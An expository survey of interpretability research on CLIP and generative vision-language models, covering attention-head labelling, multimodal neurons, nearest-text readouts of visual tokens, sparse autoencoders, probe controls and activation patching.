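1. Collect the head's contribution $\mathbf{c}_k$ for each image *k*. Embed a pool of descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part $\mathbf{r}_j$ of each text embedding that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
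2. Compute $\mathbf{r}_j\cdot\mathbf{c}_k$ for every description and image, and select the description whose values have the highest variance across images.
3. Subtract the component along the selected description from all the head's contributions and all the other descriptions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose a head's contributions for four photographs are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The text "red" lies at (1, 0), "orange" at (0.96, 0.28) and "dark" at (0, 1). The contributions projected onto these texts have variances of 9, 8.4 and 1, so TextSpan selects "red" first. It then subtracts the "red" direction, which leaves "orange" at (0, 0.28) with a variance of 0.08, so it selects "dark" next. The near-synonym "orange" ranks below "dark" because TextSpan doesn't rescale the shortened vectors. If it did, the two would tie, since they now point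 the same way.

The researchers replaced the contribution of each of the 64 heads with the part that 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything else with its mean. Accuracy was 72.8 per cent, close to the original 75.3. But *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each head's output matrix in this model has rank 64, so almost any 60 independent directions in that space would preserve most of the output. Better evidence for the descriptions is that a pool of sentences generated by ChatGPT gave higher accuracy than pools of common words or random vectors at every number of descriptions tested, from 10 to 60.

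The labels also depend on the pool of 3,498 sentences. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for extra examples of patterns they noticed, such as colours and letters, so TextSpan is more likely to find a head for colour than one for a property that few sentences mention. Like SpLiCE, it assumes that words and pictures of the same thing have similar directions.

### What the heads specialise in

For many heads, the top descriptions share a theme. One head's list begins with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Another list consists of colours, and a third contains both "Image with six subjects" and "The number fifteen". When Gandelsman and colleagues compared photographs using only the colour head's contributions, the nearest neighbours had similar colours, whatever objects they showed.

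Gentile and colleagues later labelled parts of the same model without using any images. They split each head's matrix *W* into 64 pairs of directions by singular value decomposition. In each pair, the head detects one direction in its input and adds the other to its output. They then described the output directions with words. For three heads, the labels agree well with TextSpan's:

| Head | Descriptions from TextSpan | Words for one output direction |
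|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 4 | "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" | "two girls", "doublepack" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | "ocean beach", "southern california" |
| Layer 22, head 7 | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" | "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" |

The agreement makes it less likely that these roles are artifacts of TextSpan's images or its pool of sentences. However, Gentile and colleagues' algorithm favours words that resemble those it has already chosen, so a coherent list alone isn't evidence of a coherent direction. The matrix also shows only what a head can add, while the head's actual contribution depends on the image and the attention weights.

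Other heads have no obvious role. The top five descriptions for head 4 in layer 21 are about dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent function, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or that several heads may have a clear role only when combined.

They tested the labels on Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. They chose the heads whose descriptions were about places and replaced their contributions with the mean. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts, so not all of the gain is specific to the location heads. Accuracy rose less in the other two models, from 45.6 to 57.5 per cent in a smaller one and from 37.2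 to 43.3 per cent in a larger one.

Gentile and colleagues repeated the test on ViT-L but set the location heads to zero, which gave 68.0 per cent. Removing only the directions whose words described backgrounds gave 70.6 per cent. A head labelled "location" therefore seems to contain some directions worth keeping, though the difference is small.

### Specialisation across model sizes

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) compared six models using two scores. They ran TextSpan on the heads in the last four layers and had ChatGPT give each head a label naming one property, such as "colours". The entanglement score measures how often heads share a label, and is zero if every head has its own. The association score is the share of heads for which at least three of the head's TextSpan descriptions fit its label, judged by hand.

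| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 0.343 | 0.562 |

The two large models have the lowest entanglement and the highest association, although the paper's text contradicts these figures by describing OpenAI's large model as more entangled than its smaller ones. Even in the best model, 44 per cent of heads lack three descriptions that fit their label. The entanglement score also depends on how broad ChatGPT's labels are, because "places" will cover more heads than "cities" or "beaches" would. Two heads with the same label needn't be a problem for someone who wants to remove a property, since they can remove both heads.

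### A label doesn't measure a head's influence

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used the same ViT-L model to look for attention heads responsible for gender bias. The model assigned 25,416 photographs of people to 42 occupations, and labelled 78 per cent of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39 per cent of male doctors. The researchers looked for heads whose average contribution for an occupation resembled a description of gender or age, and also added such descriptions to TextSpan's pool.

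The researchers measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if predictions are unrelated to gender and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. Mean-ablating four heads lowered the average from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly raised accuracy. Ablating four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over ten runs. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen heads, because the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and picked one by its effect on the same measure. Still, that choice alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than nine standard deviations. For age, bias fell only from 0.224 to 0.222, which the choice of thresholds could more easily explain.

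Removing head 4 in layer 23, one of the four gender heads, lowered Cramér's V for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237 and raised the share of female doctors classified correctly from 13 to 26 per cent. The method also selected this head as one of three for age, so it appears to contribute to more than one property. Removing head 2 in layer 21, another of the four, lowered Cramér's V only to 0.355, even though its top descriptions in Gandelsman and colleagues' original list are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". Removing all four heads reduced accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points, because some photographs that had been classified as "nurse" were now classified as "doctor".

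### Neurons that respond to a picture and a written name

Before researchers labelled heads, they studied neurons, a network's individual units. In 2005, neuroscientists had reported human neurons that responded to a particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether patients saw photographs, drawings or her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar units in CLIP. They studied versions whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older convolutional design, and focused on its final convolutional layer.

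The best-known example is a Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photographs of people in the costume, comic-book drawings, spiders and pictures of the word "spider". A "yellow" neuron responds to the colour and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand for a neuron associated with Donald Trump. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it most strongly, at over 30 standard deviations, were related to Trump. It also responded more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence.

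These neurons are multimodal in a narrower sense than the name suggests. A written word in a picture reaches the image encoder as pixels, just as a face does, and CLIP's text encoder doesn't process it. Goh and colleagues state that by "text" they mean writing inside images. The Spider-Man neuron therefore shows that the image encoder maps several visual forms to a common meaning, but not that images and captions share a unit or that the text encoder represents Spider-Man in the same direction. Training on captions is still a plausible reason for the common meaning, because a photograph of Spider-Man and a picture of his name are likely to have similar captions.

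Not every concept has its own neuron. Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 neurons to be interpretable, while another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the neurons' activations encoded this information either as a direction, which is what dictionary methods assume, or as some more complex structure.

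The common meaning also makes CLIP easy to fool. CLIP classified a picture of a meerkat as an iPod, with 95.5 per cent confidence, when "iPod" was written over it eight times. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack, and even handwritten notes in real photographs often work.

### Separate heads for writing and objects

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found that writing and objects largely pass through different heads in vision transformers. So even if both activate the same neurons, it may be possible to make CLIP ignore one without losing the other. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on the last fifth of the layers in five OpenCLIP models. This variant has a separate encoder for each head, so every concept belongs to exactly one head, and a shared decoder that predicts what the whole attention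 block adds.

The researchers scored each head's concepts in two ways. The first score is the average CLIP similarity among the images that activate a concept, which is high for a concept such as Siamese cats and low for one that responds to similar-looking words on otherwise unrelated pictures. The second measures how much a concept's activation depends on patches where they had inserted text. In the late layers, heads that scored low on the first measure tended to score high on the second.

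To test the selected heads, Liu and colleagues stopped them from passing on information from any patch. The table gives the five models' average accuracy at recognising objects in ordinary photographs and in two sets of pictures containing misleading words.

| Intervention | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
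| Heads chosen by dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% |

Recognition of ordinary objects would have suffered much more if it depended on the same heads. Still, the largest model lost 2.9 points on ordinary photographs. Blocking a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

Separate heads are compatible with multimodal neurons, since information about a word and about an object can pass through different heads and still end up in similar directions. But Goh and colleagues studied ResNets, while Liu and colleagues studied transformers, so no one has traced the Spider-Man neuron's response to written text through these heads.

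### Contributions that pass through later layers

The near-constant MLP contributions in the original sum don't mean that the neurons in a transformer's MLPs are unimportant. They can act indirectly, by changing what later heads copy to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, calculated this effect for neuron *n* in layer *l*:

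$$\boldsymbol{\phi}_n=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\,P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf{w}_n$$

The neuron's activation at position *i* is $p_i$, and $\mathbf{w}_n$ is the vector the neuron adds there when its activation is 1. The sum is that vector's total contribution to the output through every later head.

A simpler test is to replace the neurons' activations with their means and run the rest of the network. In layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model, this left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3 per cent, while removing only the effects in the formula left it at 29.6 per cent. The smaller intervention lowers accuracy more because later layers can't compensate for it. Such compensation, known as self-repair, can make an ablated component look less important than it is.

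Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images and lay close to a single direction in the joint space. That direction often combined unrelated concepts. The descriptions for one neuron included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. To generate pictures that CLIP misclassified, the researchers added objects that shared neurons with the wrong category. The formula leaves out effects that pass through later MLPs or through more than one attention block.

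The layer-by-layer sum doesn't work for the ResNet models in which Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons, because a ResNet sets negative values to zero after each addition, so the contributions of earlier layers no longer add up to the output. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found that the last step can still be split. These models end with an attention block that combines the neurons of the final convolutional layer, and the block's output is a sum of contributions from each pair of a neuron and an attention head.

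Neuron-head pairs were simpler units than whole neurons. When Bu and Gandelsman reduced each pair's contribution to a single direction, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7 per cent, but it fell to 66.9 per cent when they did the same for whole neurons. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its contribution through one head was strongest for clothing with butterflies on it. Some pairs still responded to unrelated things. Bu and Gandelsman also argue that whole heads are too coarse a unit, because these models have far fewer heads than concepts and each head must represent several.

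## Reading image patches inside a language model

Unlike CLIP, a generative vision-language model has no text encoder whose embeddings could label its image patches. Its language model can still use the patches, even when only a linear map connects it to the image encoder. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, by training only a linear map between them. The combined model correctly answered 39.6 per cent of the questions about photographs in the GQA dataset. LLaVA-1.5, whose training also changed the language model, scored 62.0 per cent.

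A language model trained only on text can use image patches after one matrix multiplication, which is puzzling. Perhaps the connector translates each patch into something like a word. Krojer and colleagues discuss other ideas from earlier work: language models may process any kind of sequence with little adaptation, text may teach them a good deal about the visual world, and separately trained image and language networks may arrive at similar structures. Researchers test whether visual tokens are word-like by looking for the text whose vectors lie closest to them.

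### Three ways to find the nearest text

A language model splits text into words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary item has an input vector and an output vector, and the model uses the output vector to score how likely that item is to come next. The layers in between compute vectors that depend on context, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank".

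The three main readouts all score a visual token **h** against a set of text-labeled reference vectors $\mathbf{r}_j$ and return the labels of the highest-scoring vectors.

| Readout | Reference vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | Input vector of each vocabulary item | $\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r}_j)$ |
| Logit lens | Output vector of each vocabulary item | $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j$ |
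| LatentLens | Vectors of words inside phrases, from several layers | $\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{r}_j)$ |

The logit lens works best in late layers, where the model's vectors are close to a prediction of the next word, so its results can be misleading. On a patch showing the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word, while LatentLens returned "couch".

Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens on the idea that a vector from the middle of a language model should be compared with others from the middle of the same model. They ran 2.99 million phrases from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of image regions, through each language model without any images. At eight layers, they stored up to 20 vectors for each vocabulary item, each from a different phrase. A patch of a clock tower can then match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The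 match may come from any of the eight layers, regardless of the visual token's layer.

### How often the nearest words fit

The researchers tested 15 models. They built nine by connecting each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) to each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and trained only the connectors. The other six were published models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

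For each model, lens and layer, they took 100 random patches and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the picture, with the region around the patch outlined, and the five nearest words. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the region, described a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture. To check this judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

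$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Their kappa was 0.68, which implies a chance agreement of about 51 per cent.

Averaged over all models and layers, 68 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32 per cent with the embedding lens and 24 per cent with the logit lens. Results from the older lenses also varied much more between models. With the embedding lens, 34 to 62 per cent of tokens were interpretable in the models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20 per cent in those built on Qwen2. The logit lens produced meaningful words for fewer than 25 per cent of tokens in early layers, but for 60 to 80 per cent in the late layers of the OLMo models. With LatentLens, 60 to 85 per cent of tokens were interpretable in almost every layer of the nine models.

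These percentages depend on a lenient standard. If each of five unrelated words had a 5 per cent chance of fitting the picture, 23 per cent of tokens would pass. LatentLens also has an advantage because its reference words all come from descriptions of pictures, whereas the older lenses can return fragments of computer code. Restricting the embedding lens to the same words would make the comparison fairer.

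The vocabulary can't explain most of the result, though. When Krojer and colleagues applied LatentLens to a connector trained on only 800 examples, 12 per cent of its tokens were interpretable, compared with 71 per cent at the end of training. The number of stored vectors also has little effect. In a test on three models, 67 per cent of tokens were interpretable with 1 per cent of the vectors and 72 per cent with the full set.

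### Word-like tokens come from training on captions

To find out what makes visual tokens resemble words, Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector between CLIP and OLMo in several ways. The last column of the table shows how many of a token's five nearest words matched the original model's.

| Change to the training | Interpretable tokens | Same nearest words, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
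| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom" instead of captioning | 38.1% | 0.0 |

A linear connector gives almost the same result as the usual three-layer network, so the image encoder's vectors must already have a structure that one matrix can map into the language model's space. But changing only the random seed replaced half of the patches' nearest words, usually with related ones, so a single nearest word isn't a reliable label for a patch.

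The last row comes from a model trained to identify whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture. Its visual tokens shared no nearest words with the captioning model's, and those that counted as interpretable matched a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Visual tokens therefore don't become word-like just because a language model has to use them. Generic words alone can produce a score of 38 per cent, so scores in that range are weak evidence of detailed visual content.

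Captions had a similar effect on DINOv2, the image encoder trained without text. Its visual tokens were about as interpretable as those from CLIP and SigLIP. With LLaMA3, for example, LatentLens found fitting words for 77 per cent of DINOv2's tokens and 62 per cent of SigLIP's. An image encoder's patches can therefore end up near suitable words even if the encoder never learned from text.

However, the DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions, so the share of interpretable tokens doesn't measure how much visual detail reaches the language model. For pictures of written text, the nearest words with CLIP could be exactly those in the picture, while with DINOv2 they were generic words such as "screenshot", yet both kinds of match count as interpretable.

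### Early visual tokens match middle-layer text

Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens mostly resemble text vectors from later layers of the language model, even though the tokens enter at the same point as the model's input vectors. When SigLIP's tokens entered OLMo, most of their nearest text vectors came from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the nearest vectors came from layer 16 whichever layer the visual tokens were in. The researchers call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six published models.

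A likely reason is that a word's input vector contains no context, while a patch's vector has already passed through an image encoder that combines information from the whole picture. The language model's early layers add context to word vectors and change them quickly. By layer 4, the cosine similarity between a word's vector and its input vector had often fallen below 0.4. For patches, it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

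Visual tokens are also much longer vectors than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100, so the same update changes their direction less. If a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a token of length 10, the token turns by 45 degrees, but a token of length 1,000 turns by only 0.6 degrees. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed them much as they change text tokens, but the model's visual understanding got worse.

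Fan and colleagues also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which visual tokens skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. The early layers therefore seem to add little useful information to visual tokens, which would be expected if these tokens already resemble text representations from deeper in the model. The best entry point is earlier than the layers that LatentLens usually matches, but these results come from different models.

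### Neighbours shared by almost every patch

LatentLens did worse on some larger models. It found fitting words for 86 per cent of tokens in Molmo-7B-D and 78 per cent in Molmo-72B, but only 33 to 35 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. This could have meant that larger models represent images in a less word-like way.

In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to hubs, a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. To remove the hubs, they standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, separately for visual tokens and for text. With the same models, pictures and judge as before, interpretability then stayed between about 50 and 80 per cent across all layers in the two larger models and in Qwen2-VL-7B, which had also shown a drop.

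A small example shows how a hub arises. Suppose a patch of a dog has the vector (3, 1, 0) and a patch of a bus has (3, 0, 1). The first coordinate is the same for both and carries no information about the picture. The word vectors are (1, 2, 0) for "dog", (1, 0, 2) for "bus" and (4, 1, 1) for "the".

| Word | Cosine with the dog patch | Cosine after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
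| "bus" | 0.42 | −0.82 |
| "the" | 0.97 | 0.00 |

At first, "the" is the nearest word to the dog patch and, by symmetry, to the bus patch. After we subtract the mean of the two patches from each patch, and the mean of the three words from each word, each patch is closest to its own word. The original vectors already contained the information about dogs and buses, but the shared coordinate dominated the cosine.

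Hubs also affect dual encoders. *MINER* (2026) describes them as a known problem of high-dimensional spaces and notes that a single text can score highly with many unrelated images in CLIP-based retrieval. One standard correction subtracts each item's average similarity to its nearest neighbours, which lowers the scores of items that are close to many others. *TowerBridge* (2026) measured the effect in 21 CLIP models by counting how often each COCO image appeared in the top ten results for a caption. In the median model, 28 per cent of the wrong images ranked first were among the roughly 5 per cent of images that appeared most often.

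A nearest-neighbour score can therefore be too low or too high. A meaningless hub lowers the score by hiding content that the visual tokens do have, as in the larger models. A hub such as "background" could raise it, because the word fits many pictures and would make tokens look interpretable even if they all had the same neighbour. Counting how many different words a lens returns, and checking how well they fit other randomly chosen pictures, would help detect both errors. The published correction covers only LatentLens. The older lenses may also have hubs, which could partly explain their low scores.

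### When attributes and objects become readable

Fan and colleagues used a stricter test than Krojer and colleagues. They took patches inside the boxes COCO's annotators drew around objects, and checked whether the embedding lens returned the object's label among its five nearest words. In LLaVA-1.5, it did so for about 2 per cent of these patches at the input and about 10 per cent after layer 7. These figures are not directly comparable with LatentLens's 68 per cent, because a patch of a dog's ear that matches "fur" fails this test but passes the more lenient one, and because the boxes also contain some background.

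Many visual tokens seem to contain little about the picture. Fan and colleagues found that roughly 40 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens were nearly identical across images. When they removed the tokens that were repetitive and received little attention, about 30 per cent of the total, the average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. The other 60 per cent or so of tokens, which were not nearly identical across images, carry information specific to the image. LatentLens finds a similar share interpretable in the same model, but no one has tested whether these are the same tokens.

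Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, looked for the point at which objects become readable inside LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. They stopped the encoder after each layer, passed its output through the connector and most of the language model, and applied the logit lens. On 50 photographs, words for attributes, such as "fur" and "yellow", became more common from encoder layer 5, peaked at about layer 15 and then gave way to names of objects, such as "bear". They conclude that the encoder recognises local features first and then combines them into objects.

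The order is plausible, but the method may exaggerate it. The connector was trained to translate the encoder's final output, not vectors from layer 5. An early layer might already distinguish bears from rocks in a form the connector can't translate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a separate connector for each layer would be more rigorous. They argue that the existing one should still work because each layer's output remains part of the final sum. But that sum also includes everything the later layers add, so the connector may not work on an early layer's output alone.

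The logit lens can also fail on newer models. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, used it to map where a model represents a queried object and found that the maps often worked poorly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They attribute this to image information moving from visual tokens to text tokens. To counter it, they added a training loss that raises the probability of "cat" on patches inside a cat's bounding box and lowers it elsewhere, which made the maps much sharper. But this loss directly trains visual tokens to do well on the logit lens, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original tokens lacked the information or held it in a form the lens couldn't decode.

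### Sparse autoencoders inside the language model

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can test how well a whole vector fits a dictionary, not only which text is nearest. Venhoff and colleagues left Gemma unchanged so that they could use SAEs already trained on its text vectors, one for each layer. They applied these SAEs to visual tokens, then measured the reconstruction error and counted the active concepts. For 1,000 examples, they also asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three strongest concepts matched the picture.

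All three measures reached their final levels around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens match the language model's concepts only in the middle-to-late layers. This seems to contradict LatentLens, which finds readable tokens from the input onwards.

Much of the conflict may arise because the methods compare visual tokens with text from different layers. Venhoff and colleagues test early-layer visual tokens against an SAE for early-layer text, whereas LatentLens also searches text from later layers. If a visual token at the input resembles text at layer 16, LatentLens will find the match, but an early-layer SAE will reconstruct the token badly. The length of the visual token vectors may add to the error, because at the same relative error, a vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared error. Measuring error relative to each vector's length, and applying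 later-layer SAEs to early visual tokens, would show how much of the disagreement these two factors explain.

Training an SAE on both image and text tokens again raises the question of whether the two share units. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1 per cent of concepts for images and text of the same ImageNet category in LLaVA-1.5, and found some overlap for most categories. In *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, Shu and Li trained a joint SAE on LLaVA's vision and language activations and found pairs of units whose activity was highly correlated for concepts such as food and animals. Both results show that images and text activate related units, but correlated units can still have different directions, as in dual encoders.

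Units also respond less selectively to images than to text. Liao and colleagues scored how specific each unit in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is to a single concept, and the average at layer 15 was 0.49 for images and 0.87 for text. A unit for park benches might also respond to grass. Sets of units also don't always act independently. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) found that changing one set of task-related units in Qwen3-VL-8B could slightly improve its reasoning, while changing two sets together made it worse.

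### A textual component in visual tokens

Resemblance to text may come at a cost. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that training pushes visual tokens so close to text that a component common to all text hides what the patches show. They collected token vectors from captions and used principal component analysis to find the directions $\mathbf{k}_1,\dots,\mathbf{k}_K$ along which these vary most. For a visual token **v** and the mean text vector **m**, their alignment score is the share of the token's length that lies along these directions:

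$$\text{Align}(\mathbf{v})=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big((\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{k}_i\big)\mathbf{k}_i\big\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m}\rVert}$$

The score was high in the early and middle layers, but leaving out the top few directions lowered it sharply. These directions were nearly the same for captions from different datasets, so they seem to reflect text in general rather than particular subjects. However, the absolute score needs a baseline because it rises with *K*. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.5 with 1,024 directions.

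Saini and colleagues then removed the top directions from the visual tokens and trained linear probes to recognise COCO's 80 object categories. The probes did better at every layer, which the researchers take as evidence that the textual component masks visual information. The masking can't mean that the information was absent or linearly unreadable before. If *P* is the projection that removes the directions, then

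$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(P\mathbf{v})=(P\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

so for any probe **w** on the cleaned tokens, the probe *P***w** gives exactly the same scores on the original ones. The removal must have helped the probe to learn a better rule from limited data, perhaps by taking away directions that vary a lot but say little about objects.

Removing the directions also reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture, from 52.8 to 45.6 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 35.2 to 29.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, 75.1 per cent instead of 77.9, so part of its improvement may come from more cautious captions or from the loss of some visual information. Qwen2.5-VL mentioned slightly more of them, which more strongly supports the claim that the removed directions contain little information about the picture.

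The textual component and the hubs may be related, since a component that many tokens share can dominate their cosine similarity with text. In both cases, a visual token can move closer to text without representing its own patch any better.

### Visual content without a name

Even the best text match accounts for only a small part of a visual token. In some of Krojer and colleagues' models, the cosines between visual tokens and their nearest text vectors at layer 16 clustered at 0.15 to 0.20 and at 0.35 to 0.40. At a cosine of 0.40, the text vector's direction accounts for 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the token's squared length. When the researchers had GPT-4o write better phrases for 20 tokens, the average cosine rose by only 0.017.

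The remaining 84 per cent may still be possible to name. It includes whatever component all visual tokens share, and a patch may also match several words that a single neighbour can't combine. Fan and colleagues drew objects small enough to fit inside one patch. Of the six objects the model recognised, it also gave the right colour and number for five. One visual token can therefore hold information that takes several words to express.

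The remainder may also contain visual details that have no common word, such as the exact curve of an edge or the grain of a surface. A lens that returns text can't distinguish these details from noise, and neither can dictionaries of words for CLIP. Words for shape and texture made up less than 1 per cent of LatentLens's matches, while nouns made up nearly half. Krojer and colleagues point out that Visual Genome's phrases mostly name objects, so the pattern may reflect the phrases rather than the visual tokens.

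A nearby word that fits a patch is evidence that the two have something in common in the language model's space, unless that word is close to every other patch too. It doesn't show that the model uses this similarity when it answers, which Krojer and colleagues say they haven't tested. The lack of a fitting word is even weaker evidence that the patch lacks the information. The model trained to answer "top" or "bottom" needed its visual tokens to convey where objects were, but the words nearest to those tokens were hardly more specific than "upper" and "outside".

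## Whether information that can be read out is used

A probe or a nearest-word readout can recover information that the model doesn't use when it answers. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is positive for every red traffic light and negative for every green one, and the second follows the same pattern only most of the time. If the model's answer depends only on the second coordinate, a probe on the first always identifies the color correctly, but changing the first never changes the answer.

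A probe can also miss information that the model uses. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a generative vision-language model answered questions about certain concepts with at least 93 per cent accuracy, while no probe for those concepts exceeded 67 per cent. Three of these concepts described part of a person, such as hair or skin. The probes read the average of many visual tokens, which may have diluted information that only a few tokens contained.

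### Controls on the probe

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task itself instead of reading out something the model has already worked out. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. A word's grammar doesn't predict its random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

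$$\text{Selectivity}=\text{Acc}_{\text{real task}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{random labels}}$$

A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its success may be weak evidence about the vectors. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

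Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so different strategies work best on the two tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74 per cent on random labels and 94 per cent on the real ones. It had the worst selectivity in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Vectors that clearly identify a word also make its random label easier to memorise, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

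Selectivity also does not rule out that the probe relies on a correlated cue, such as a dog's breed when it is meant to read the dog's size. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether its answer changes.

### Changing the representation

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the standard method, activation patching. It needs two inputs with different answers, such as photographs of a red and a green traffic light. The researcher runs the model on the first and saves one component's activation. They then run it on the second with the saved activation in place of the original. Let *LD* be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "green". The component's effect is

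$$\text{recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{second}}}{LD_{\text{first}}-LD_{\text{second}}}$$

If *LD* is 4 for the red light and −2 for the green one, and patching the component raises the −2 to 1, the component recovers half of the difference. The second input can also be a damaged version of the first. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to all the visual tokens and then restores one component at a time.

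Another kind of intervention, steering, adds a chosen direction to a vector. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, found that probes could often recover the true number of objects even when the model gave the wrong number. In InternVL2-1B, they moved the vector away from the probe's direction for the model's answer and towards its direction for the true count. Accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 per cent on one of four synthetic datasets and by less on the others, while random directions didn't help. But choosing the direction requires knowing the true count, so the intervention supplies the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can change the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model was already using that direction.

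Even successful steering may not depend on the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another, then repeated the questions with a blank grey image. Each question in the table had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

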